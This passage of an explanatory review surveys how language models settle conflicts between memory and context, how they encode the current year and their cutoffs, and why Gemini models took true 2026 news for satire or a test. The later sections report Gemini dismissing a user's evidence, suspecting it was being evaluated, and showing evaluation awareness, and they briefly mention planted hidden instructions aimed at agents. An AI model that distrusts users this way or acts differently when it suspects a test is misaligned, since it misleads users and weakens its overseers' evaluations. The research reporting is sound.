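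The models still carried information about the university they did not choose. When the researchers multiplied by five the output of the heads that most favored that university, the four models switched to it in 84% to 99% of cases. Because this intervention amplifies activity already present in the run, it is better evidence that an answer was present but overridden than an experiment that brings in activity from elsewhere. It worked less well on real-world facts, switching the answer in 48% to 78% of cases, probably because real names appear in the original training data in many uncontrolled ways.

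The researchers also looked for heads that might settle conflicts in general. They selected heads that ranked among the top contributors in at least half of the cases, then patched them with activity from the consistent version. This switched the answer in at most 52% of the fictional cases and 29% of the real ones. They concluded that separate circuits probably retrieve the competing facts, and that the one with the stronger signal for a prompt determines the answer. However, they intervened only on attention heads and selected them coarsely, so a dedicated mechanism for settling conflicts could still exist.

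Conflict within a model's memory also matters for how it responds to new information in context. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the text of a keynote lecture, reports that context was less likely to persuade a model about facts that change over time, such as who governs a country, or that are in dispute. This was the most consistent predictor of whether context would fail to persuade the model, ahead of the fact's popularity. One might expect a model to give way more easily on a fact that has changed many times, since its memory of that fact should be less settled.

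Huang and colleagues found a seemingly opposite result. On questions where a model gave a different answer each time it was asked, it returned to memory only 3% of the time after reading a document. But the two studies sort questions differently. A model could consistently name Maduro in answer to a question whose true answer changes.

### CK-PLUG: adjusting the next-token probabilities

Several methods let a developer choose which source a model relies on, and their successes and failures are also evidence about the losing answer. CK-PLUG, from Bi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, changes neither the weights nor the activity inside the network. For each token of the answer, it gets two sets of probabilities from the model, p₀ without the document and p₁ with it. It then compares their entropies:

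H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

CG = H(p₀) − H(p₁)

CG stands for confidence gain. If it is negative, the document has made the model less certain, and CK-PLUG treats the token as a point of conflict. It then gives each candidate token x the score

α log p₀(x) + (1 − α) log [p₁(x) / p₀(x)]

and converts the scores back into probabilities. The first term is the remembered answer and the second is what the document added. The developer sets α between 0 (rely on the document) and 1 (rely on memory). Only tokens that rank near the top on one term or the other are eligible, which keeps out nonsense.

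Suppose a model is completing "Maduro is currently in" and can choose only "office" or "custody". It gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 without the news report, and 0.4 and 0.6 with it. The entropies are 0.47 and 0.97 bits, so CG is −0.50 and CK-PLUG intervenes.

| Setting | "office" | "custody" |
|---|---|---|
| Without the report | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| With the report, unadjusted | 0.40 | 0.60 |
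| α = 0 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| α = 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Automatic (α = 0.67) | 0.65 | 0.35 |

At α = 0.5, p₀ cancels out of the formula and leaves the square root of p₁, so the tokens rank the same as with no adjustment. This explains why the method's measured results at 0.5 are close to those without adjustment.

Bi and colleagues gave models false documents and, among the answers that matched either the model's memory or the document, measured the share that matched memory. For Llama 3 8B this share was normally 43.5%, and CK-PLUG could move it as low as 9.9% or as high as 71.9%. Given a passage in which the Habsburg capital was Montreal, the model answered Montreal with CK-PLUG's α set to 0 and Vienna with α set to 1.

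When the researchers skipped the check for conflict and applied the formula to every token, the share of Llama 3 8B's outputs that contained either answer fell from 83.7% to 53.8% at α = 0. With the check, it was 82.4%. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with an older method that always boosts the document's influence. The older method raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 36.5% to 47.5% on a test with swapped names but lowered it from 81.4% to 58.5% on ordinary trivia. The paper's own method first uses the model's attention to predict whether there is a conflict, and avoids most of this loss.

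CK-PLUG's check detects uncertainty rather than disagreement, though. If the report had raised the model's probability of "custody" to 0.95, entropy would have fallen to 0.29 bits. CG would then be positive, so CK-PLUG would do nothing, even though the answer had changed.

The automatic mode has a bigger problem, which is that it can only push a model back toward memory. It sets α, the weight on memory, to H(p₁) / (H(p₀) + H(p₁)), so the source with the lower entropy counts for more. But CK-PLUG only intervenes when H(p₁) is larger than H(p₀), so α is always above 0.5 when it is used. In the example, the automatic mode changes the answer from "custody" to "office" because the model's prediction had lower entropy before the news was added. On six standard tasks with documents retrieved from Wikipedia, the mode mostly improved results slightly (Llama 3 8B went from 45.2% to 46.5% on one set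 of questions). It is probably a poor choice for news that contradicts something the model predicts with high confidence.

### ParamMute: turning down the feed-forward layers

Huang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B each question five times without a document and kept the answers it gave at least three times. They sorted these answers by whether each agreed with an accurate document, then measured the share of active units in each feed-forward layer. More units were active for answers that contradicted the document, mainly in layers 60% to 85% of the way through the network. Their method, ParamMute, takes the eight layers where this difference was largest and multiplies their activations by a factor λ, normally 0. It then briefly trains the model to give the right answer a higher probability with the document than without it.

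The method used to choose these layers has a weakness. The model produced both groups of answers from memory, and the groups differed only in whether the answers agreed with an accurate document. The extra activity might therefore reflect error rather than reliance on memory. The interventions are better evidence because they tested what the model did when given a document.

Across six sets of questions on which the model's memory was wrong, ParamMute raised the share of responses containing the document's answer from 63.4% to 69.5% and lowered the share containing the remembered answer from 10.9% to 6.2%. Either training or suppression alone produced most of this change. Training alone gave 69.5% and 7.0%, and suppression alone gave 68.6% and 6.3%. On a separate test in which the documents were false, the share containing the document's answer rose from 22.5% to 69.8%, so the model became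 more faithful to its context but less accurate.

Turning off the eight layers greatly impaired the model's mathematics. With no document to consult, it solved 9.9% of a set of school problems, compared with 64.1% for a model given only ordinary training on the same data. Turning the layers halfway back on, at λ = 0.5, raised the score to 54.4%, and turning them fully on raised it to 63.7%. So suppression hadn't destroyed the ability, but the layers clearly do more than store facts about the world.

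### ReCon: training on two kinds of conflict

In ReCon (November 2026), Ma, Song and colleagues use reinforcement learning, which changes the weights to make successful answers more likely. Their term "balanced learning" refers to a balance between problems where documents contradict each other and problems where documents contradict memory, not between trusting memory and trusting documents.

The need for it comes from how the training measures success. The model answers each question five times, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the size of the update depends on how far each score is from the average of the five:

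A = (score − mean) / standard deviation

If one of five answers is right, its A is 2 and each of the others gets −0.5. If all five are wrong, every A is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. A type of conflict that the model nearly always gets wrong therefore contributes little to training. ReCon compares the average size of A for the two types. When one type's average falls too far below the other's, ReCon takes a failed attempt at a question of that type and has the model retry from a point where the model's uncertainty jumped.

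After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.4 out of 100 on conflicts between documents and 74.2 on conflicts with memory, measured by word overlap with the correct answer. With ReCon, it scored 82.0 and 83.0. Adding extra attempts without regard to conflict type left the score on memory conflicts at 74.2, so attention to type seems to matter. CK-PLUG, which involves no training, scored 63.2 and 47.7, but ReCon had trained on questions from the same collection. On a collection that neither had seen, ReCon still scored higher overall, 58.7 to 40.5.

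| | CK-PLUG | ParamMute | ReCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Next-token probabilities | Eight feed-forward layers, plus brief training | The weights |
| Main result | Memory's share adjustable from 9.9% to 71.9% | Document's answer in 69.5% of responses, up from 63.4% | 82.8 overall, against 76.6 for ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Main cost | Two predictions per token; automatic mode favors memory | Mathematics score falls from 64.1% to 9.9% while the layers are off | A training run with extra attempts, on questions with known answers |

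ReCon looks like the best of the three for a developer who wants correct answers, because it rewards the correct answer whichever source it comes from. CK-PLUG and ParamMute leave someone else to decide which source to trust, although CK-PLUG is far easier to adjust. ReCon shows the least about what happens inside the model to the answer it doesn't give, since ReCon's tests score only the final output.

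### What becomes of the losing answer

The memorized answer remains in the weights and can sometimes reach the output even when researchers try to suppress it. Huang and colleagues examined 50 of ParamMute's errors and found that in 11 the model had answered from memory despite the suppression. In 8 of those 11, it gave the same wrong answer five times out of five. Some facts must therefore reach the output by routes that don't depend on the eight layers ParamMute suppresses.

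When the model answers from the document, whether the remembered answer is also active seems to depend on the case. For named subjects, much of it is suppressed before recall. For rival facts in the weights, both are active and one is suppressed in the last layers. *CoRect* (2026) describes a related pattern in wrong answers. The correct answer often had a high probability in the middle layers that later dropped, in 128 cases only at the last layer. CK-PLUG can't distinguish these possibilities, because it gets the remembered answer from a separate prediction made without the document. When it recovers Vienna, this shows that the weights still contain Vienna, but not that Vienna was active while the model was answering Montreal.

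These experiments don't establish that the model still believes the losing answer. They mostly measured a single short answer in models with fewer than 15 billion weights, and a component that makes the word "office" more likely in one sentence may have no effect on anything else. Some heads also promote the remembered answer with one passage and the document's answer with another, so they can't be a fixed record of what the model thinks. Researchers use probes to look for more stable representations of belief, but probes have problems of their own.

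None of these studies tested whether a model can still use a suppressed answer elsewhere in the same run. Researchers could test this by having a model read the report, confirm that Maduro is in custody, and then draft the letter, while they trace which components produce the name after "Dear President". If the feed-forward layers that showed little activity during the question became active during the letter, the old answer would still be able to affect what the model does.

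## Does a model have one idea of what year it is?

A model needs to know the current date to reconcile what it learned about Maduro in training with a later report of his capture. Developers often supply the date in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's first message. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) left GPT-5.1's system prompt empty, but the model could still give the date because OpenAI's servers had added it without showing it to them.

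A model could repeat that date when asked and still write as if it were an earlier year. To test for this, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measures in two ways which year a model treats as current.

### The year a model states and the year its verbs imply

The declarative current year is the year a model states when asked. To measure it, the researchers used ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged the model's most likely answer to each.

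The researchers infer the associative current year from the verb tense a model predicts. A model should continue "In 1960 there" with "was" or "were", and "In 2045 there" with "will". For each year, the researchers add up the probabilities of "was" and "were", and separately those of "is", "are" and "will", then take the first year in which the past-tense total is smaller. They group present with future because "is" can also describe a future event, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled".

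For example, suppose a model continues "In 2021 there" with "was" at a probability of 0.48, "were" at 0.22, "is" at 0.05, "are" at 0.06 and "will" at 0.11. The past total is 0.70 and the other total is 0.22, so the model treats 2021 as past. The same sums for later years might come out like this:

| Prompt | "was" + "were" | "is" + "are" + "will" |
|---|---|---|
| In 2021 there | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| In 2022 there | 0.52 | 0.40 |
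| In 2023 there | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| In 2024 there | 0.12 | 0.81 |

The past first loses in 2023, so this model's associative current year is 2023, whatever it answers when someone asks for the date.

The switch also appeared with other openings, such as "In the magic show in 2021, there magically". The researchers report that it also appears when the verb comes before the year, as in "The mood was celebratory in 2021", but the evidence for this is weaker. In that test, sentences in both tenses became less likely once the year passed the model's cutoff, which could be simply because training text rarely mentions later years.

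### Where each year comes from

The associative year comes from pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured it in 13 base models, which have only been pre-trained. It differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for an older method that checks how well a model predicts texts from different dates. The associative year was exactly right for four models, a year or two early for eight, and late for one. The early errors probably arise because people keep writing about a year long after it ends, so text collected in late 2023 contains relatively little about 2023.

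The researchers could check the link to training text in the OLMo 2 family of models because its training data is public. These models are pre-trained on a large web collection, then on a smaller, curated one. The version with one billion weights switched tense at 2021 after the first collection and at 2023 after the second. Counts of how often each verb followed phrases like "In 2021 there" put the switch at 2020 in the first collection's text and at 2024 in the second's.

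The declarative year settles only later, in supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example conversations. Before this stage, the small OLMo 2 model stated 2011 on average, with a standard deviation of 15 years across prompts. Some of that spread comes from prompts like "Write a story. Story: The year is", since a story can be set in any year. After fine-tuning, the model answered 2023 to every prompt, and its average confidence in its answer rose from 6% to 60%.

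Fine-tuning teaches the model to give one consistent answer about the year, and the years in the fine-tuning conversations determine which answer it gives. When the researchers retrained the model without any example containing a number of 1000 or more, it still settled on a single year, but that year was 2021. When they instead added 200 to every year in the data, the model stated 2223.

The years given by the two measures seem to depend on different processes. After normal fine-tuning, however, both are close to 2023, as one would expect if the model had a single idea of the present.

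### A tense for every year

The researchers searched the residual stream of OLMo 2 7B for a single direction that controls tense. For example, they ran the model on "In 2035, there", replaced the value along that direction with the value from "In 1960, there", and checked whether the predicted next word changed from "will" to "was". They found a direction that worked in layers 4 to 22, at the last token of the year. Swapping the value along a random direction succeeded only 14% of the time, which was the share of pairs that needed no change of tense.

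The direction also responds to numbers that aren't years. Values taken from arithmetic prompts such as "7 * 8 + 1945 is" changed the tense more than 90% of the time in several early layers, but much less often in late ones.

This direction marks whether the year mentioned in the sentence is past. The experiment didn't find a stored "now" that the model compares that year with. The researchers liken the process to factual recall, so the model may have learned a tense for each year much as it learned a capital for each country. If so, the associative current year is just the point where the learned tense changes from "was" to "will".

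To study the declarative year, they switched off the attention or feed-forward parts of five neighboring layers at a time. The parts that mattered differed between "What is the current year?" and "Date today:". The first token of the prompt often mattered most, even when it had nothing to do with time. They concluded that the model has no consistent mechanism for stating the year, and none that it shares with tense. This is weaker evidence than the tense result, because the method was cruder and tracked only the first three digits of the answer, so it could not have distinguished 2021 from 2024.

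### Attempts to move both years

If the two years shared a mechanism, changing one should change the other. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried three ways of making such a change in the small OLMo 2 model: stating a year in the system prompt, fine-tuning on conversations with shifted years, and editing the weights. One kind of edit changed a single fact, the year that completes "The current year is", while the other changed which tense the model associates with each of many years.

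Each cell below gives the stated year, then the tense year. The system-prompt results come from a model that the researchers fine-tuned with a system prompt stating the year.

| Target | System prompt | Shifted conversations | Edit to stated year | Edit to tenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
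| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Across the 351 target years from 1900 to 2250, the system prompt set the stated year correctly 94.6% of the time and the tense year 1.7% of the time. Without the special fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. Editing the tenses brought the tense year within six years of all eight targets tested, but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023.

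The 1.7% figure overstates how serious the problem would be in ordinary use. The tense year always fell between 2019 and 2030, so at most 12 of the 351 targets could have matched. Ordinary use doesn't require a model to write as if it were 1900, and a real deployment date is usually a year or two after the cutoff. The system prompt moved both years correctly for 2029, the nearest future target in the table.

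That match may be partly luck, because the measure records only the first year for which the model no longer favors the past tense. The researchers also scored how far the tenses for all years were from a clean switch at the target year, with 0 meaning a perfect switch. For 2029, the score was 0.91 with the system prompt and 0.09 after the tense edit. So the model that was told it was 2029 still used the wrong tense for many years, or was very unsure of the right one.

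Fine-tuning on shifted conversations moved the tense year further than the system prompt did, but only toward the fairly near future. Fine-tuning seems to work better for facts. In *Set the Clock* (2024), fine-tuning Llama 2 to answer as of 2021 or 2022 gave better results than prompting it to, even though the fine-tuned model's prompts contained no date.

The researchers repeated the system-prompt test on Google's Gemma 3 models and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. Three of the Qwen models stated the target year correctly every time, but their tense years matched it for 0.6%, 1.1% and 53.3% of targets. The largest, with 27 billion weights, scored 53.3%, the best of any model. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, because the equally large Gemma model scored 25.6%, while the Gemma model with 4 billion weights scored 39.9%.

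Still, 53.3% is about 187 exact matches, spread over far more years than a fixed habit could cover. The stated date clearly influences tense in that Qwen model. The paper's general conclusion, that associative years are hard to change by prompting, fits the small OLMo 2 model much better than it fits this one.

### Is a tense habit a belief about the date?

Under the working definition, a belief guides answers and actions across many situations. So if the associative year were a belief about the present, it should also affect how the model handles tasks that don't mention a year.

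Van Adrichem and colleagues tried two such tasks on OLMo 2. In one, the prompt named an event without its year, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". The models favored the past tense even for events after their cutoff. This isn't a very good test, because sentences that begin "During the Winter Olympics" are usually about Games that have already happened.

The other task was to name the latest instance of something that recurs, such as the host of the most recent Winter Olympics. Answering PyeongChang implies that the year is between 2018 and 2021. Base models gave the answer that was right at their cutoff 4% of the time, and a real but older answer 81% of the time. After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer 54% of the questions and gave up-to-date answers to 25%. Their answers implied different years, mostly earlier than the year their verbs implied.

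The tense result also has a simple explanation that involves no belief about the present. Someone completing the sentence "In 2024 there" in an undated newspaper might guess from the other articles that the paper is from 2022, and write "will". They could do this while knowing that it is now 2026, because they would be estimating when the text was written. A base model does the same kind of completion, so its associative year may be an estimate of when a typical document was written.

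This explanation works less well for an assistant, because it writes its reply in the present. If the system prompt gives the year as 2058, the assistant should write about 2035 in the past tense. The small OLMo 2 model switched tense at 2030 rather than 2058, so its verb tenses were inconsistent with the year it stated.

The year stated in the context isn't a much better candidate for a belief. A model with "The current year is 2058" in its context can answer correctly just by copying the four digits. Neither year guides enough of the model's behavior to meet the working definition of belief, although both might count as beliefs under theories of fragmented belief.

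A stated date can also affect answers that have nothing to do with the date. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave nine models school mathematics problems and changed only the date in the system prompt, using every day of 2024. On average, accuracy differed by 7.75 points between a model's best and worst dates. No date was consistently better, and in a separate test on one model, rewording the system prompt had about as much effect. So a change in behavior after a change of date doesn't show that the model has understood the date.

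A model's actions are a more useful test of what year it assumes than the verbs it uses. In *Cursor+Sonnet4 thinks it's 2024?* (May 2025), a thread on the forum of the programming tool Cursor, a user reported that Claude Sonnet 4 kept adding "2024" to its web searches. Telling the model the date seemed to help. This is one person's impression, but the wrong year affected the model's searches and could have led it to outdated pages.

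The strongest systems may do better than any model in the Stanford tests, which covered only open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't release the weights of their flagship models, so outside researchers can't edit them.

Some related evidence comes from larger models. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 multiple-choice questions about past US economic figures and share prices, and asked it to state with each answer whether it already knew the outcome or was predicting it. When the prompt told GPT-5 to answer as of a date just before each outcome, the share of answers it claimed to know fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. For example, when told that it was 31 December 2020, it denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021, then picked the correct answer, $55.51.

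The date changed what GPT-5 said about its knowledge but not its answers, which looks similar to the split in OLMo 2. But the prompt asked the model to pretend, and a person pretending that it is 2020 still remembers what happened in 2021. Giving a model the real current date, later than its cutoff, is a fairer test, and this often fails to update the facts it gives too. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested models that had learned of Vietnam's 2025 merger of provinces. With the current date in the system prompt and reasoning off, 10 of the 12 models still gave only the old province in at least 68% of their answers.

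### When does a model's knowledge end?

To treat its training knowledge as old, a model needs to know both the current date and when that knowledge ends. The published cutoff can be a poor guide to when it ends. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) instead estimates this from a model's answers to questions about news events. The language model DeepSeek-V3 drafted about 8,400 questions from news reports published from 2021 to 2025. The researchers checked these by hand and kept 1,713, about seven a week, on events that a model couldn't easily have predicted. DeepSeek-V3 also scored each tested model's answers from 0 to 2, and a statistical procedure looked for dates at which the scores dropped abruptly.

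| Model | Developer's cutoff | Cutoff the model states | Drops in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Nov 2024 | Oct 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Feb 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | Sept 2021 | Sept 2023 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Not published | 2023 | Aug 2022, Feb 2023, June 2023 |

The models' own statements about their cutoffs were often the least accurate. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave September 2021 as its cutoff, two years before its scores dropped. That was the cutoff of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, so GPT-OSS may have learned the date from text that older chatbots wrote. The cutoff a model states, like the current year it states, may reflect its training text.

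Several models' scores dropped more than once. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterward. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that these partial cutoffs correspond to different training phases, such as a main stage that ended in early 2023 and later additions of more limited data.

One reason to doubt that explanation is that more than a dozen models, from companies including Amazon, Meta, Mistral and Moonshot, had a drop in February 2023. They are unlikely to have all ended a training phase in the same month. They may have relied on the same public web collection, or the later questions may concern less famous events. The prompt also told models to write "I don't know" when unsure, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 47% of the questions in its middle period, up from 29%, so some of its lower score may be due to caution rather than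 missing knowledge.

Newer models' knowledge also ends gradually. On the leaderboard that Pęzik and colleagues maintain, GPT-5 averaged 1.86 on events from May 2024 and 0.51 on those from September, the last month before its published cutoff. It still scored 0.29 for November. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) also warns that a model's knowledge can run a few months past its stated cutoff. Claude Opus 4.5's knowledge instead declined before its listed cutoff of August 2025. Its score fell sharply after January of that year and was 0 for August.

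A model's knowledge can also end at different dates for different subjects. Meta gives December 2023 as the cutoff for Llama 3.3 70B. The model's scores on news dropped in February and September 2023. Qian and colleagues found that its accuracy on US economic figures and share prices fell to chance for dates after mid-2021, although it still claimed to know the answers for dates up to early 2023. Even with the correct current date and published cutoff, such a model could treat economic figures from 2021 as if they were from the end of 2023.

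## Why do some models take true news for fiction or a test?

A model whose training data ends in 2024 may take a news report from 2026 for fiction, a joke or a test. The best-known case is Gemini 3, which Google released on 18 November 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had access a day early and told the model that the year was 2025. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes his post on X, which says that the model "refused to believe me that it is 2025". It dismissed his attempts at proof and suggested that he was trying to mislead it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model had training data only through 2024 and was not connected to the internet at first. Once it could look things up, it accepted the date, expressed astonishment and apologised.

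This is one researcher's account of one conversation, but other people have reported similar experiences. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) mentions users who replied to Karpathy with stories of trying to convince models of facts such as who held political office. Eight months earlier, in *Time craziness from the past*, a user of Google's developer forum described showing Gemini 2.5 a screenshot of a phone with the date on it, which the model called "hypothetical". *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a November 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, reported that Gemini 3 often took ordinary use for an evaluation.

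Karpathy's model had no way to check what he told it, so some doubt was reasonable. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), by the programmer Jeff Kaufman, collects cases in which Gemini had a working search tool and so didn't have that excuse. When he asked Gemini 3 Pro who leads the Department of War, it correctly named Pete Hegseth. But in its visible reasoning, it had noted that the search results had 2026 dates and referred to a second Trump term, which "screams alternate reality or satire to me". On another question, it called the results "almost certainly simulated" and supposed that someone was testing it. The prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, and the model took this as further evidence of a test.

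Kaufman found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but used a lot of time and computation to get there. He gives only four examples, and he picked the topic because he had already noticed the problem, so they can't show how common it is. Missing knowledge doesn't easily explain them either. If the model's training data ran through 2024, it included Trump's election victory that November, and the model should not have treated a second Trump term as implausible. Perhaps the data contained too little text about the last weeks of the year for the model to learn the result reliably.

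The most systematic measurement is in Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, published in June 2026. The company's interpretability team used 800 prompts asking models to summarize documents from 2026, and had another model flag any response that expressed skepticism about the year. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro both showed this "date confusion", while Olmo 3, an open model, did not. In a quick test by a commenter on Google DeepMind's post, Google's open Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 models also disbelieved the date, but not much more than Alibaba's Qwen3.5, so the problem probably isn't unique to Google's models. It is unclear whether Gemini 4 still has it, since these tests used earlier models.

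### A Bayesian example

A model can weigh the evidence correctly and still reject true news if it starts with a bad assumption about when people will be using it. Gemini 3's rejection of true news therefore doesn't necessarily mean it was bad at weighing evidence.

Let L be the claim that the model is running well after its cutoff, and let E be the evidence, a set of search results with 2026 dates. Bayes' rule gives the probability of L after seeing E:

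P(L | E) = P(E | L) P(L) / [P(E | L) P(L) + P(E | not L) P(not L)]

Suppose such results are 0.9 likely if L is true, and 0.01 likely if it is false, because someone would have to have faked them. Suppose also that the model starts with a probability of only 0.001 that L is true. Then

P(L | E) = 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999) ≈ 0.083

After seeing the results, the model assigns only about an 8% probability to running well after its training cutoff, so it still rates the results as probably fake. If its starting probability had been 95%, the same evidence would have raised it to 99.94%.

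For both models, the search results multiply the odds in favor of L by 90, which is 0.9 divided by 0.01. The models' odds differ afterward only because they differed before, so the fault is in the assumption about time.

One might object that 0.01 is too low for a model that often meets invented documents. The last column below therefore uses 0.3 instead.

| Starting probability of late use | After the results, if fakes are rare (0.01) | After the results, if fakes are common (0.3) |
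|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 47.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 82.6% | 13.6% |
| 0.5 | 98.9% | 75.0% |
| 0.95 | 99.9% | 98.3% |

A model that initially gives the date a 0.95 probability of being correct accepts it even if fakes are common, while one that starts at 0.001 rejects it even if fakes are rare.

A starting probability of 0.95 is, if anything, too low for a model that talks to the public, since nearly all of its use comes months or years after the cutoff. Even a test of the finished model takes place after the cutoff. Gemini's reasoning confused the question of whether a document is genuine with the question of what year it is. Suspecting a test might be a reason to doubt a particular document, but it is hardly a reason to think the year is 2024.

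These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the probability that Gemini 3 assigned to late use, and its written reasoning contains no such calculation. A low value is plausible because Van Adrichem and colleagues found that models tend to place the present near their cutoff. They cite Karpathy's exchange as an example of the harm that a wrong sense of the date can cause.

Karpathy may have failed to persuade the model because it did not treat his pieces of evidence as independent. In the example, independent pieces would each multiply the odds by 90, so even from 0.001 a second piece would bring the probability to 89% and a third to 99.9%. But if the model suspects that one person is faking everything, it expects one fake to be followed by others. The second article is then about equally likely whether or not the date is real, and the probability stays near 8% however many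 articles arrive. A suspicion this general is itself a fault, because no document could remove it. But a model that started at 0.95 would have accepted the first article and had no need for the suspicion.

Models can also take news for fiction because of its content. When Kaufman asked which language models were at the frontier, Gemini described "GPT-5.2" and "Grok 4" as speculative. A model that expected people to use it a year after its cutoff would also expect to see unfamiliar product names, so those names would not be evidence of fiction.

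### Where the assumption comes from

Every language model has a training cutoff, but most don't take true news from after it for fiction or a test, so the cutoff alone can't explain why some do. People have suggested that the cause is heavy reinforcement learning in artificial settings, overfitting to benchmarks, or training to distrust planted text.

Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause. Developers build the tasks, perhaps with simulated users and search results. A model that spends much of its training on these tasks might learn that its surroundings are usually artificial, which would be true during training but false afterward.

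Google DeepMind's experiments count against a simple version of this idea. The base version of Gemini 3 Flash already showed date confusion after only supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training set, varying the source of the answers. The confusion persisted with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. It did not persist with the answers Olmo 3 had learned from, which came from two other models, and results were similar with answers from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The base model, its cutoff and the prompts stayed the same, so the example answers must have made the difference.

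The team then looked at the 734 prompts for which either set of answers mentioned a date. Date confusion appeared when Gemini wrote the answers to these prompts and the Olmo data supplied the rest, but not when the team swapped the two sources. Yet deleting the 734 prompts from the Gemini version had almost no effect. Gemini's other answers seem to have carried enough of the same outlook to bring the confusion back, unless the model also saw examples of how to treat a date normally. This fits the Bayesian account fairly well, because deleting examples leaves the model's assumption about the date unchanged, while good examples supply a new one.

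Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* makes the same point more broadly. Versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only supervised fine-tuning behaved much like the released products on a range of safety tests, including one that measured how often the model showed awareness of being evaluated. The researchers don't extend the finding to other companies' models. The finding also doesn't rule out an indirect role for reinforcement learning. Another model writes the example answers used in fine-tuning, and if that model picked up its suspicions through reinforcement learning, fine-tuning could pass them on.

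The evidence is weaker for overfitting, the idea that a model trained to do well on benchmarks starts to mistake other situations for benchmarks. A review of the model, *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, describes it as very good at "hitting marks" and argues that its benchmark performance is real but came with drawbacks. The LessWrong post on Gemini's evaluation paranoia adds that the model could reproduce a "canary string", a random identifier that benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can exclude them from training. This suggests that some benchmark material got into the training data, although the model could also have learned the string from web pages that discuss it. Even if the training data did include benchmark material, that doesn't show that the material made the model suspicious.

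Training models to resist hidden instructions might also contribute. Attackers put these instructions in web pages in the hope that an AI agent will obey them, and a model trained to resist them could come to distrust retrieved text in general. This would explain doubts about search results better than it would explain why Gemini took a date in its prompt for part of a test. The explanation is a guess, because none of the experiments above varied this kind of training.

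### Believing a report and accepting it

Gemini answered correctly about the Department of War but described the source as satire in its reasoning, which leaves open whether it believed the source. Philosophers distinguish between believing a claim and accepting it for some purpose, and this distinction seems to fit the case.

In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker uses "acceptance" for a family of attitudes that includes belief, assumption, and supposition for the sake of argument. Someone who accepts a claim treats it as true for the time being and sets aside the possibility that it is false. L. Jonathan Cohen, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), separates belief from acceptance more sharply. He describes belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, which people can't simply decide to have. Acceptance is a decision to use a claim as a premise. A defense lawyer can accept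 that a client is innocent, and argue accordingly, without believing it.

In *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context*, published the same year, Michael Bratman stresses that acceptance can vary with the situation, while belief, at any one time, does not. A builder planning a budget may take it for granted that every cost will come in at the top of its range, but would name a lower figure if asked to bet on the final total. The builder's beliefs are the same on both occasions, but the cautious assumption is useful only for planning the budget.

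Acceptance describes Gemini's reasoning well. On the question about simulated search results, it wrote, "I intend to answer based on the provided data as 'current reality'". It chose to use a premise for the purpose of answering, despite having said it thought the premise was false. Cohen's version is awkward to apply because it makes belief depend on feeling, and whether language models feel anything is disputed. Bratman's version needs only a difference in how widely a claim guides behavior, which is close to the working definition of belief used here.

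However, Gemini may have just learned to write "this is simulated" when it sees a late date, and the phrase may have little influence on anything else. It picked up the habit from another model's example answers, which is how a turn of phrase would spread, though a real assumption about the date could spread that way too. If the phrase is only a habit, Gemini believes neither that the news is fiction nor that it is true.

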